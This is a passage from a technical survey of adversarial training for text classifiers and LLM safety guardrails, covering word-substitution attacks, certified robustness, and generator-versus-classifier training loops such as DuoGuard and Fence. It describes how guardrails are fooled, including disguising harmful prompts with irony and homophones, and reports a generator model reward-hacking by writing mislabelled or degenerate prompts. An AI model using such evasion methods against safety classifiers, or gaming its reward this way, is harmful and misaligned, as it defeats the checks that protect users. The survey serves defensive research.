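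Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, made the search fast enough to attack every batch as BERT trains. Their attack also takes suggestions from a masked language model, but it drops those whose counter-fitted vectors are far from the original word's. It then keeps the word that moves the classifier's internal representation of the text furthest in the direction that raises the loss. This training cut TextFooler's success rate from 87.6% to 25.1% on AG News, a set of short news articles, and from 99.0% to 75.3% on IMDB. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points, perhaps because the synonym filter removed the swaps that hurt A2T-MLM. The weaker result on IMDB may be due to text length, since IMDB reviews average 292 words and AG News articles 44, which gives the attacker many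 more words to try replacing in a review.

### What a search misses

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) measured how far a search falls short of finding the worst case by keeping the set of edits small enough to test every variant. Huang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to judge the sentiment of film-review sentences and allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. After adversarial training with HotFlip, the network classified 74.9% of sentences correctly under HotFlip attacks, but it classified every variant correctly for only 25.8% of sentences. HotFlip missed, for example, that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" turned a negative verdict positive.

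With up to three synonym swaps instead of typos, the two figures were 76.8% and 74.6%. A sentence had at most 5,136 variants with synonym swaps, compared with about 1.4 million with typos. A search therefore seems to approximate the worst case fairly well when each text has a few thousand variants, but it can be badly misleading when there are a million.

A search that uses little compute can also make a larger model look more robust than it is. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* tests a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and changes the most promising ones. BERT's accuracy on MR was 84.2% without an attack, 59.8% under A2T and 19.5% under the genetic algorithm. Part of that gap comes from the genetic algorithm's looser edits. It changed 21% of the words, against 12% for A2T, and had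 no filter for part of speech or overall similarity. In one review, it changed "figures from the real-life story" to "numerals from the real-life story".

### Comparison with paraphrases and with noise on word vectors

Searching over words is slow, and there are two faster ways to get varied training data. The developer can generate new texts once, before training starts, without using the classifier. For example, back-translation translates a text into another language and back, as Ribeiro and colleagues did to find their rules. Alternatively, the developer can leave the text alone and add a little noise to the word vectors, using a few gradient steps to find harmful noise, as with images.

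*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared these approaches on a small version of BERT. The success rates below are averages over four word-substitution attacks.

| Training | Success rate, MR (%) | Success rate, IMDB (%) | Clean accuracy, IMDB (%) | Fine-tuning time, IMDB (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
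| Ordinary | 62.0 | 63.8 | 93.5 | 79 |
| Masked-word augmentation (SSMBA) | 60.3 | 61.0 | 93.5 | 113 |
| Back-translation | 56.5 | 41.6 | 93.4 | 211 |
| Search: A2T | 56.1 | 59.5 | 92.6 | 1,601 |
| Search: A2T-MLM | 57.2 | 49.2 | 92.7 | 1,494 |
| Search: BERT-Attack | 56.1 | 52.6 | 92.6 | 1,495 |
| Noise on word vectors, smoothness penalty (LDS) | 61.5 | 71.4 | 93.2 | 163 |
| Noise on word vectors, worst-case loss (PGD-AT) | 60.5 | 66.2 | 93.8 | 158 |

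Altinisik and colleagues conclude that searching over words gives better robustness than the other approaches. Their results support this only by a narrow margin on MR, and on IMDB, back-translation beat all three searches in about a seventh of the fine-tuning time. A back-translation system is a learned generator that ignores the classifier, so on IMDB, richer text generated without the classifier's feedback did better than single-word edits chosen with it.

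Yoo and Qi found the opposite on IMDB, where back-translation lowered A2T's success rate only from 42.9% to 33.1%, while training with A2T lowered it to 12.7%. They generated about the same number of examples with each method, whereas Altinisik and colleagues generated one paraphrase for every original text but kept the recommended settings for A2T, so they may have had about five times as many examples from back-translation as from A2T. The two studies also used models of different sizes. A2T training raised clean accuracy slightly for Yoo and Qi but lowered it by 0.9 points for Altinisik and colleagues.

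Adding noise to word vectors gave the best clean accuracy but did little against word swaps, and on IMDB it made them more successful. This is probably because small amounts of noise rarely move a word's vector as far as that of another real word.

### Bounding all the edits at once

Interval bound propagation extends the sum of per-word minima to neural networks. For each position in the text, a program looks up the vectors of all permitted words and records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These limits form a box that contains every permitted vector. The program then carries the limits through the network layer by layer. If a unit calculates $\sum_j a_j z_j + b$ and each input $z_j$ lies between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$, its highest possible output is

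$$b + \sum_{a_j > 0} a_j u_j + \sum_{a_j < 0} a_j \ell_j,$$

and exchanging $u_j$ and $\ell_j$ gives the lowest. At the last layer, the program compares the lowest possible score for the true label with the highest possible score for every other label. If the true label still wins, no combination of permitted words can change the verdict, and the program has certified the text.

The bound can fail even when the classifier is robust. Suppose a word has the vector (1, 0), its only synonym has (0, 1), and the classifier adds the two coordinates and subtracts 0.5. Both words score 0.5, but the box also contains the point (0, 0), which scores −0.5 and corresponds to no word. Slack of this kind can build up from layer to layer, so the developer has to train the network to keep the bounds tight. Certified training minimizes a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper bound,

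$$(1-\kappa)\, L(\theta, x, y) + \kappa\, \bar{L}(\theta, x, y),$$

and enlarges the boxes gradually from a single point to full size.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* reports the following accuracies. The genetic attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy.

| Classifier and training | Under genetic attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network, ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
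| IMDB, with four random variants per review | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| IMDB, certified training | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| SNLI, Decomposable Attention, ordinary | 40.3 | 1.4 |
| SNLI, with four random variants per pair | 70.8 | 1.4 |
| SNLI, certified training | 73.7 | 72.4 |

On SNLI, where the attacker could change only the short hypothesis, training on random edits brought almost as much measured robustness as certified training, but on long reviews it brought less than half the gain of certified training. Developers of an entailment classifier may not need to search for the worst-case edits or compute a bound to resist synonym swaps, unless they want a guarantee.

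Certified training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB, and each pass through the data took two to four times as long. But certifying 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with typos, certified training raised accuracy over all variants to 73.1%, from 25.8% with adversarial training, but clean accuracy fell from 79.0% to 74.2%. Against synonyms, it raised accuracy over all variants by only 1.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points.

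Giving all synonyms the same vector would guarantee robustness without computing any bounds, but synonym lists form long chains. In the IMDB experiments, merging every chain put 19,122 of the 50,000 words into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Certificates for transformers

Interval bounds work for shallow networks, but *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they became too loose to certify anything for BERT. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoided this problem with randomized smoothing, which uses only the network's outputs. Their program makes many versions of a text by replacing every word with a random member of that word's substitution set, runs the classifier on each version and returns the most common label.

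The guarantee rests on overlap between the sets. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym whose substitution set is 90% the same, the swap makes no difference to the random draw nine times in ten. Let $v(x, c)$ be the share of random versions of $x$ that the classifier labels $c$, and let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap between the set for word $i$ and the set for any of its synonyms. Then for every text $x'$ that the attacker can reach,

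$$|v(x', c) - v(x, c)| \le q, \qquad q = 1 - \prod_i q_i.$$

The true label is safe if its share of the vote leads every other label's by more than $2q$, since the attack can lower its share by up to $q$ and raise another label's by up to $q$. With two replaceable words and overlaps of 0.9, $q$ is 0.19, so the lead must exceed 0.38. A vote of 75% to 25% is therefore certified, but a vote of 65% to 35% is not. The program estimates the shares by sampling, so the certificate holds at a chosen level of statistical confidence.

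An ordinary BERT classifier scored 91% on clean IMDB reviews and 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. With smoothing, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of reviews, even when the attacker could change every word that had a synonym. Results depend heavily on the task. On Amazon reviews, they certified 24.9% with a convolutional network, compared with 14.0% from interval bounds.

The size of the substitution sets determines the balance between accuracy and robustness. With at most 20 words per set, a convolutional network reached 88.5% clean and 65.6% certified accuracy on IMDB. Raising the limit to 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and raising it to 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%. Large sets contain unrelated words. The 2022 causal-intervention study found a steeper drop in clean accuracy in its own tests, where SAFER fell from 96% to 82%.

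*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models, certifying them against word substitutions with 1,000 altered versions of each input. That is practical in an evaluation, but a guardrail that screens every message would need a thousand runs per message instead of one. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) also aim to certify robustness, and both permit only swaps between a word and its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors. Such a certificate doesn't cover inserted words or reordered sentences, and it depends on the list of neighbours being right. If the list contains a false synonym, certified training teaches the classifier to ignore a real difference in meaning.

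### Why open-ended text gets no such guarantee

Interval bounds require the vectors of every word permitted at each position, and smoothing requires the overlap between known sets of words. A generator that writes whole sentences provides neither, and because its outputs vary in length and structure, there are no fixed positions at which to bound the word vectors.

A language model typically assigns a nonzero probability to every possible text, so if $S(x)$ contained everything the generator could write, a classifier could be robust only by giving all texts the same label. The developer would have to restrict $S(x)$ to rewrites that preserve the true label, and there is no formula for identifying them.

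Sampling gives a weaker assurance. If a classifier correctly handles 3,000 paraphrases drawn independently from a generator, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 0.1% of that generator's paraphrases. But an attacker needs only one failure and may use a different generator.

### Searching for violations of logic

In textual entailment, a search can leave the list of synonyms behind without needing a label for each new text. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, used rules about how a classifier's answers should fit together:

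- Every sentence entails itself.
- If $a$ contradicts $b$, then $b$ contradicts $a$.
- If $a$ entails $b$, then $b$ does not contradict $a$.
- If $a$ is neutral towards $b$, then $b$ does not contradict $a$.
- If $a$ entails $b$ and $b$ entails $c$, then $a$ entails $c$.

A classifier that breaks one of these rules has made a mistake somewhere, even if nobody knows the true labels. For the second rule, Minervini and Riedel measure the violation as

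$$J(a, b) = \max\big(0,\; p_\theta(\text{contradicts} \mid a, b) - p_\theta(\text{contradicts} \mid b, a)\big).$$

The search starts from sentences from the training data or a language model. It changes a word, deletes a phrase or inserts a phrase from another sentence, and looks for the edit that makes the violation largest. A language model filters out implausible sentences. Training then minimizes the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the worst violations found.

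Classifiers of the time often broke the rules. When the Decomposable Attention Model labelled a pair from the SNLI training data a contradiction, it gave the reversed pair a different label 16.7% of the time. An LSTM-based model did so 46.2% of the time, and in 23.8% of cases it failed to label a sentence as entailing itself.

Minervini and Riedel tested the training on the 100 SNLI test pairs on which a model was most inconsistent, plus the reversed pairs, which they labelled by hand. The Decomposable Attention Model's accuracy rose from 47.4% to 83.3% on the set built from its own inconsistencies. It also rose from 55.7% to 71.4% on the set built from those of another model, ESIM, so the benefit extended beyond its own weak points. Accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test barely changed, from 86.3% to 86.4%. As with the rules of Ribeiro and colleagues, the training and the test targeted the same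 fault, so the large gains do not show robustness in general.

A classifier can also be consistent but wrong. One that answered "entails" for every pair would satisfy all five rules, and only the ordinary loss on labelled examples would penalize it.

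## How to train a generator against the classifier

A synonym search can try every word on its list and keep the one that hurts the classifier most. Because a neural generator has no such list, the developer has to adjust its parameters so that it more often produces texts the classifier gets wrong. Developers usually do this in a loop where the generator writes examples, the classifier trains on them, and the classifier's errors become the generator's training signal.

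The loop adapts generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method in which one network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. Developers who use that method usually want to keep the network that produces the images, but here they want to keep the classifier and use the generator only to train it.

### One generator per label

AdvEntuRe was the first system to use such a loop for textual entailment. Kang and colleagues built a separate generator for each label, each of them a sequence-to-sequence model, which reads one sentence and writes another word by word. Training went as follows:

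1. Train the classifier on the original data.
2. Train each generator on the original pairs with its label, so that it learns to write a hypothesis for a given premise.
3. Take a batch of original pairs, have the generators write new hypotheses for the premises, and add some rule-based examples.
4. Update the classifier to lower its loss on the original and new examples together.
5. Update the generators to raise that loss, then return to step 3 with the next batch.

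Kang and colleagues made 30 passes through the data in this way. They gave the label "contradicts" to everything the contradiction generator wrote and did not check these labels afterward.

Step 5 is difficult because a sentence is a series of discrete word choices, so the developer can't pass a gradient directly from the classifier back into the generator. Kang and colleagues instead negated the classifier's loss, a single number, and used it in place of the generator's usual word-by-word loss. This resembles REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes an output more or less likely depending on its reward.

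Kang and colleagues scored the generators by the classifier's average loss over the whole batch. Suppose a batch contains four generated sentences with losses of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 3. The average is 0.8, and every word in all four sentences gets that score, so the three easy sentences get as much credit as the hard one. The actual scores were even noisier because the average also included the original pairs and the rule-based examples, which the generators had not written. Hard sentences appear more often in batches with a high loss, so the generators can still learn from this score, but slowly. Kang and colleagues mention scoring each example separately as future work.

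Their results don't show that the feedback helped. On the full SNLI data, the classifier reached 84.4% accuracy with rules alone and 83.3% with rules and adversarially trained generators. When they tested the generators without rules, they kept them fixed after step 2, so they didn't compare a fixed generator with the same generator given feedback. They found that using the generators for all labels worked better than using any one of them, and they credit the adversarial framework for this, but they say those runs used fixed generators too.

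### A policy limited to WordNet

*LexicalAT* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) scores each example separately and gives the generator much less freedom. The generator is a small LSTM that assigns one of five actions to each word in a review. It can keep the word or replace it with a synonym, a more general word, a more specific word or a "neighbour", which is another word under the same general term, such as "fox" for "wolf". WordNet supplies the replacement, so the edits are rule-based, but a trained policy determines where they apply.

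The reward for an edited review $\hat{x}$ is the drop in the log-probability of the true label:

$$r = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid \hat{x}).$$

An edit that lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.3 gets a reward of 1.10, and one that lowers it to 0.85 gets 0.06. Xu and colleagues subtract the average reward before updating the policy. If the average is 0.4, the update makes the first edit more likely and the second less likely. A single score for the whole batch could not distinguish the two edits in this way. At each step, they update the policy, then train the classifier on the edited review and again on the original.

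On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, this training raised an LSTM classifier's clean accuracy from 80.6% to 81.6%. Its accuracy rose from 69.9% to 76.4% on sentences edited by a policy trained against an LSTM, and from 68.8% to 74.6% on sentences edited by a policy trained against a convolutional network. Some gains in clean accuracy were tiny. BERT's accuracy on the RT dataset rose from 88.57% to 88.68%, a difference of about one sentence in a test set of 1,089.

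Xu and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over random synonym replacement to the learned policy. But the random method used only synonyms, which seem to have mattered little. Removing synonyms from the policy's options left the LSTM's average accuracy over three datasets at 66.2%, while removing neighbours lowered it to 65.4%. The policy's wider choice of words could therefore explain the advantage just as well as the feedback could. The main results also use different sets of actions for different datasets. With all five actions, the LSTM scored 75.76% on RT, slightly below the 75.85% it reached with ordinary training.

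Replacing words with their neighbours is reasonable for sentiment classification, but in textual entailment it would often change the label. For example, "A fox is asleep" does not entail "A wolf is asleep".

### One round of DuoGuard

DuoGuard, a guardrail trained by Deng and colleagues, has half a billion parameters and covers English, French, German and Spanish. About 81% of its two million original examples are in English, so the generator was used mainly to add examples in the other three languages. The generator is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with few built-in refusals. It is instructed to use an English prompt as inspiration for a new one in the target language, keeping the same domain but making the prompt more natural for speakers of that language. Safe and unsafe prompts have separate instructions.

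A round has five steps:

1. The generator writes eight new prompts for each original one.
2. A filter removes refusals and prompts whose length differs from the original's by more than 200 characters. It also removes prompts whose harmfulness, as rated by the generator's base model, does not fit the intended label.
3. The current classifier labels the remaining prompts, and those it gets wrong join the training set.
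4. The developers train a new classifier from the base model on the enlarged set.
5. They pair prompts that the old classifier got wrong with prompts that it got right, and train the generator to prefer the former.

Deng and colleagues restart the classifier in each round to keep training stable. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which applies a similar loop to Chinese, does the same to avoid overfitting from repeated training. The restart adds relatively little time, since a round of DuoGuard took about 48 hours to generate prompts and 16 to train the generator, but only 10 to train the classifier.

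Step 5 uses direct preference optimization, a method for training a language model on pairs of outputs. For a preferred prompt $\tilde{x}_w$ and a rejected one $\tilde{x}_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\phi(\tilde{x}_w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{x}_w)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\phi(\tilde{x}_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{x}_l)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $p_\phi$ is the generator and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its reference version. The loss falls when the generator raises the probability of the preferred prompt, relative to the reference, by more than that of the rejected one. Because both prompts started from the same original, the signal shows which of several similar texts was hard. It is still a coarse signal. A prompt whose correct label got a probability of 0.45 counts as much as one whose correct label got 0.01.

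The two guardrails differ in how they treat a bad text that fools the classifier. DuoGuard never uses a prompt whose harmfulness rating conflicts with its label as the preferred half of a pair, but uses it as the rejected half if no correctly classified prompt is available. Yu and colleagues have the generator score the quality of its own output. If better pairs are lacking, they prefer a misclassified prompt with a low score to a correctly classified one with a high score, which rewards the generator for poor text that fools the classifier.

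### What the generator's objective favours

The preference loss is a practical substitute for the generator's side of the minimax objective introduced earlier, which is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

For a fixed classifier, this has an exact solution. The derivative with respect to the probability of a single text is

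$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x}) - \beta \log \frac{p_\phi(\tilde{x})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{x})} - \beta.$$

At the maximum, the derivative must be equal for all texts, since otherwise the generator could gain by moving probability from one text to another. Solving for $p_\phi$ gives

$$p_\phi(\tilde{x}) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{x})\; p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})^{-1/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The generator starts from the reference probability of each text and multiplies it by a factor that grows as the classifier does worse.

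Suppose the generator can write only three texts:

| Text | Reference probability | Classifier's probability for the correct label | Solution at β = 1 | Solution at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.405 | 0.176 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.275 | 0.162 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.320 | 0.662 |

At β = 1, the weights are 0.6/0.95 = 0.632, 0.3/0.7 = 0.429 and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and dividing each by their sum, 1.560, gives the probabilities in the table. At β = 0.5, the exponent is −2, so the denominators are squared and the weights become 0.665, 0.612 and 2.5. The classifier gets only text C wrong, and halving β roughly doubles how often the generator writes it. The generator would also write mislabeled texts more often, because a good classifier gives a wrong label a low probability, so the loop depends heavily on the label filter.

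Deng and colleagues set β to 0.01, which makes the exponent −100. At the exact solution, texts A and B together would have a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. Their generator surely stayed far from that solution, because they trained it for only one pass per round at a very low learning rate. In practice, the amount of training limits the generator at least as much as β does.

Yu and colleagues vary β during training by measuring how strongly the generator already favours the preferred prompts in a batch and comparing this with a running average. If the batch value is 1 and the running average is 0, they multiply β by σ(1)/σ(0), which is about 1.46. β therefore rises on pairs the generator has already learned to separate and falls on those it has not. Their 8-billion-parameter guardrail reached an F1 of 89.8 on their own Chinese test set, compared with about 77 for Qwen3Guard-8B. The test set came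 from the same pipeline as part of the training data, which gives their model an advantage.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Deng and colleagues prove that their game has a Nash equilibrium, where neither the generator nor the classifier can do better by changing its strategy alone. They also prove that if the two take turns playing their best responses, their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor each time.

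The proof assumes that each side has a separate probability for every text and can move directly to the best possible set of probabilities. In a real network, changing the parameters to fix one text also changes the output on others, and gradient training may not find the best parameters. The actual loop also trains the classifier on the original data and on mistakes from all rounds so far, while in the theorem the classifier responds only to the generator's current output.

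The theorem also assumes that the generator's labels are correct. If some are wrong, the classifier reproduces them at equilibrium. In the proof, the classifier's best response to a text is to give each label a probability proportional to how often the generator writes that text for that label. Suppose half the prompts in the original data are safe and half are unsafe, and the generator writes some harmless question three times as often when asked for an unsafe prompt as when asked for a safe one. The best response is then to give the question a 0.75 probability of being unsafe, even though it is harmless.

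Finally, β has to be large enough to satisfy

$$\frac{4}{\delta\, \beta\, m\, \gamma^{\,1 + 1/\beta}} < 1,$$

where $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that the classifier may give to any label, $m$ is a lower limit on how often each text occurs, and $\delta$ is a lower limit on $Z$. Suppose there are only 1,000 possible texts and $\gamma$ is 0.01. Then $m$ is at most 0.001, $\delta$ is about 1, and β has to exceed roughly 400,000. With a β that large, even a text whose correct label gets a probability of only 0.01 becomes about 0.001% more likely than under the reference model. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only for a generator that hardly responds to the classifier. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so the loop may also converge at β = 0.01, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

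### DuoGuard's results

Deng and colleagues report these F1 scores on six English benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DuoGuard (0.5 billion parameters) | LlamaGuard 3 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 |

In German, DuoGuard averaged 71.9 and LlamaGuard 3 averaged 61.3. DuoGuard took 16 milliseconds per input, compared with 59 for LlamaGuard 3. These are strong results for a small model, but DuoGuard's original data included the training sets of ToxicChat and BeaverTails, and much of the remaining lead comes from RTP-LX. On the other three benchmarks, LlamaGuard 3 averaged 69.3 and DuoGuard 67.2.

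The DuoGuard classifier's scores before and after each round give some indication of how much the generated prompts contributed. A comparison with LlamaGuard can't show this, because the two models learned from different original data. After one round, DuoGuard's scores rose substantially in all three non-English languages, most of all in Spanish and German. After the second round, the Spanish and German scores had caught up with the French ones.

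The generator had not been trained when it wrote the first round of prompts, so the classifier's mistakes affected which prompts entered the training set but not how the generator wrote them. Only 13% of these prompts were in English, compared with 81% of the original data, so the improvement may come mostly from having more text in the other languages. Ordinary data had a similar effect in a separate test. Adding the original French examples to an English training set raised F1 from 51.3 to 65.2 on a French translation of the OpenAI benchmark, and by 12.9 points on a German translation. Deng and colleagues did not run the loop with a generator that stayed fixed throughout, so their results don't show how much the generator's training helped.

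The final DuoGuard training set also worked for other models. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on it averaged 76.2 in English, and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged 75.7, even though the smaller DuoGuard classifier had selected the hard prompts.

DuoGuard did less well in an outside test. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025), which presents a competing guardrail, compared it with PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol, a model of the same size trained on natural conversations and translations in 17 languages. On six English benchmarks, DuoGuard averaged 73.2 and PolyGuard 87.3. On translated versions, DuoGuard scored 73.8 in French and 76.9 in German, while PolyGuard scored 86.6 and 84.7. DuoGuard did better on Cultural Kaleidoscope, whose labels reflect local cultural norms, scoring 76.6 to PolyGuard's 55.3. Instructing its generator to write for speakers of each language might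 have helped, though one dataset is weak evidence. The two models' original data differ too much for this comparison to show whether an adaptive generator helps, but a developer with a large translated dataset may do well without one.

### Training against something other than the current classifier

Updating the generator as the classifier changes takes a lot of computation, and some methods avoid it. Liu and Sun (2023), in *End-to-end Adversarial Sample Generation for Data Augmentation*, trained their generator once, against a frozen classifier, and reused its output for other models. One part of the generator marks the words to change and another rewrites the text. A continuous approximation to the word choices lets gradients flow from the classifier to the generator, so the method needs no reinforcement learning. Augmenting the IMDB data took 4 minutes, compared with 36 hours for the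 A2T search.

Adversarial training mostly improved robustness to the generator's own attacks. BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews altered by the generator rose from 69.3% to 92.2%, but under TextFooler it rose only from 1.7% to 12.0%. On SNLI, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 86.2% under the generator's attacks and from 0.9% to 1.9% under TextFooler.

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, removed the classifier from the loop. They wanted guardrails for two applications at JPMorgan Chase, the bank where they work, and had harmless queries from real users but few harmful ones. Their generator is a language model that writes harmful queries. A second language model sees one real and one synthetic query, decides which is which, and explains its decision. A third step summarizes which features gave the synthetic queries away and which caused confusion, then revises the generator's instructions without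 updating its parameters.

This loop rewards realism, and a realistic query may still be easy for the guardrail to classify. Realism still helps because every harmful example in the training data is synthetic and every harmless one is real, so a guardrail could score well just by learning to recognize synthetic text. That would be useless against real attackers. The same overlap caused a problem with the second model. When Lakara and colleagues revised its instructions as well, it drifted from separating real and synthetic text to separating safe and harmful text, so they kept its instructions fixed.

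They tested the guardrails on real queries with human labels and report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. For prompt injections, which are attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.92 after training on data from the full loop and 0.86 after training on data that the generator wrote in a single pass. For off-topic queries, it scored 0.66 with the full loop and 0.45 with the single pass. The off-topic test set has only 200 queries, 154 of them safe, so a guardrail that labeled every query safe would have an accuracy of 77% and a macro F1 of about 0.44. The guardrail from the full loop had an accuracy of 76%. It caught some off-topic queries but also flagged at least as many safe ones.

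Training can also alternate between two goals. *ToxiGAN* (2026) uses one generator for each class of toxic text and trains each generator to make its text more toxic at odd steps and more authentic at even steps.

### What a learned generator can add

A learned generator can change a whole sentence. Given a premise about a person on a horse jumping over an airplane, Kang and colleagues' contradiction generator produced a sentence about someone riding through a field with a dog. None of their rules could have added the field or the dog. A generator also processes the whole sentence before choosing a word, so it may avoid errors such as "catches some atmosphere". Other changes are hard to express as rules. Yu and colleagues prompted language models to disguise harmful Chinese prompts with irony, cultural allusions and words that sound alike. DuoGuard's generator could produce text in languages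 for which the developers had few examples.

All of these abilities come from what the generator learned before it was trained against the classifier. In the exact solution above, feedback only multiplies the reference probability of each text. A text that the reference model can't produce stays impossible, and a very rare one stays rare unless β is small. At β = 1, if the reference model produces a text once in a trillion samples and the classifier gives its correct label a probability of 0.01, the text becomes at most 100 times as likely, or once in ten billion samples.

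AdvEntuRe's generators may have added so little on SNLI because they were trained on the same pairs as the classifier. Kang and colleagues suspect that after training on such a large dataset, a generator mostly reproduces sentences from its training data, which the classifier has already learned to label. WordNet, by contrast, contains facts missing from SNLI, and DuoGuard's generator was trained on far more text than any guardrail dataset contains. On small datasets, where the generated sentences are noisier, Kang and colleagues think the noise itself can make the classifier more robust.

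They did not measure how much their generators copied from the training set, but a developer can easily do so by counting the generated hypotheses that already appear there. Comparing the classifier's loss on generated examples with its loss on held-out original examples also helps. If the generated examples are no harder than the originals and their wording is close to that of the training set, more of them will probably add little.

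## How to check labels and keep the generator from exploiting errors

A generated example can fool a classifier because it is subtle or because its label is wrong, and the classifier's loss doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose a guardrail gives a harmless question a 0.95 probability of being safe. The loss is 0.05 if the question is correctly labeled "safe", but 3.0 if it is mislabeled "unsafe". A well-disguised harmful request that the guardrail also considers 95% likely to be safe has the same loss of 3.0. A generator rewarded for high loss can therefore write ordinary questions when the developer asked for harmful ones, which is easier than disguising harmful requests.

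Wrong labels matter more as the classifier improves. Suppose 5% of generated examples have the wrong label and the classifier recognizes the true label of any example 90% of the time. It will disagree with the assigned label on 14% of all examples, 9.5% because the classifier is wrong and 4.5% because the label is wrong, so about a third of the apparently hard examples are mislabelled. If the classifier's accuracy rises to 98%, the two figures become 1.9% and 4.9%, and 72% of the apparently hard examples are mislabelled. Label checks are therefore most important in the later rounds of a loop that trains on the classifier's mistakes.

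### A generator rewarded with the classifier's loss

Ilin and colleagues, who work at Apple, ran such a loop with a guardrail of 300 million parameters and a generator of 7 billion, a version of the Mistral model with few refusals. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train the guardrail on cleaned prompts from three public datasets, ToxicChat, WildGuard and SALAD-Bench.
2. Calculate its loss on each training example, discard the 20% with the highest loss, and keep those of the rest whose loss is above average. Fine-tune the generator on these.
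3. Have the generator write 10,000 new prompts, and train the guardrail further on them.
4. In a second version of the experiment, train the fine-tuned generator by reinforcement learning before it writes the 10,000 prompts.

In step 4, the reward for a prompt with loss $r_i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole batch. If four prompts have losses of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 3, their rewards are −0.59, −0.59, −0.55 and 1.73. Unlike AdvEntuRe's batch-wide score, this gives the credit to the prompt that earned it. But if the fourth prompt has a high loss only because its label is wrong, the generator learns to write more prompts with wrong labels.

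The guardrail's results on the ToxicChat test set were:

| Source of the generated training prompts | F1 | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| The same, after one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| The same, after two rounds | 0.470 | 0.694 |

F1 depends on the threshold above which the guardrail flags a prompt. The area under the precision-recall curve covers all thresholds, so it measures how well the guardrail ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones. Ilin and colleagues write that fine-tuning the generator brought the greatest improvement. This is true of the area under the curve, but F1 fell by 11 points.

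The guardrail probably flagged too many harmless prompts after this training. Its F1 rose from 0.839 to 0.874 on HarmBench, which contains only unsafe prompts, so flagging more of them can only raise the score. Most ToxicChat prompts are harmless, so flagging more of them adds false alarms, which lower F1. If this explanation is right, the developer could recover much of the loss on ToxicChat by choosing a new threshold on held-out prompts. A new threshold would not reverse the drop of 8 to 10 points in both metrics after the second round of reinforcement learning.

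Ilin and colleagues read the generated prompts and found that the generator had started writing unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and the reverse. One of the "safe" prompts is a request for a way to manipulate people into believing that something is happening. But another is a question about the causes of mass shootings for a history project, which is harmless and a useful example for a guardrail that overreacts to violent words. They don't report how many labels were wrong, so some of what they call reward hacking may have been the hard examples they wanted.

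The generator could also stop writing meaningful text. When reinforcement learning was less constrained and rewards varied little, it soon produced rows of asterisks, long runs of the word "and", and code comments repeating that something was "good enough for now", all labeled "safe". A guardrail may misclassify such text if it was not trained on anything similar, but learning to classify it does not help with real prompts. Ilin and colleagues also found that the guardrail needed at least three passes through its data before the loop began. Otherwise, the generator could earn its reward with trivial examples.

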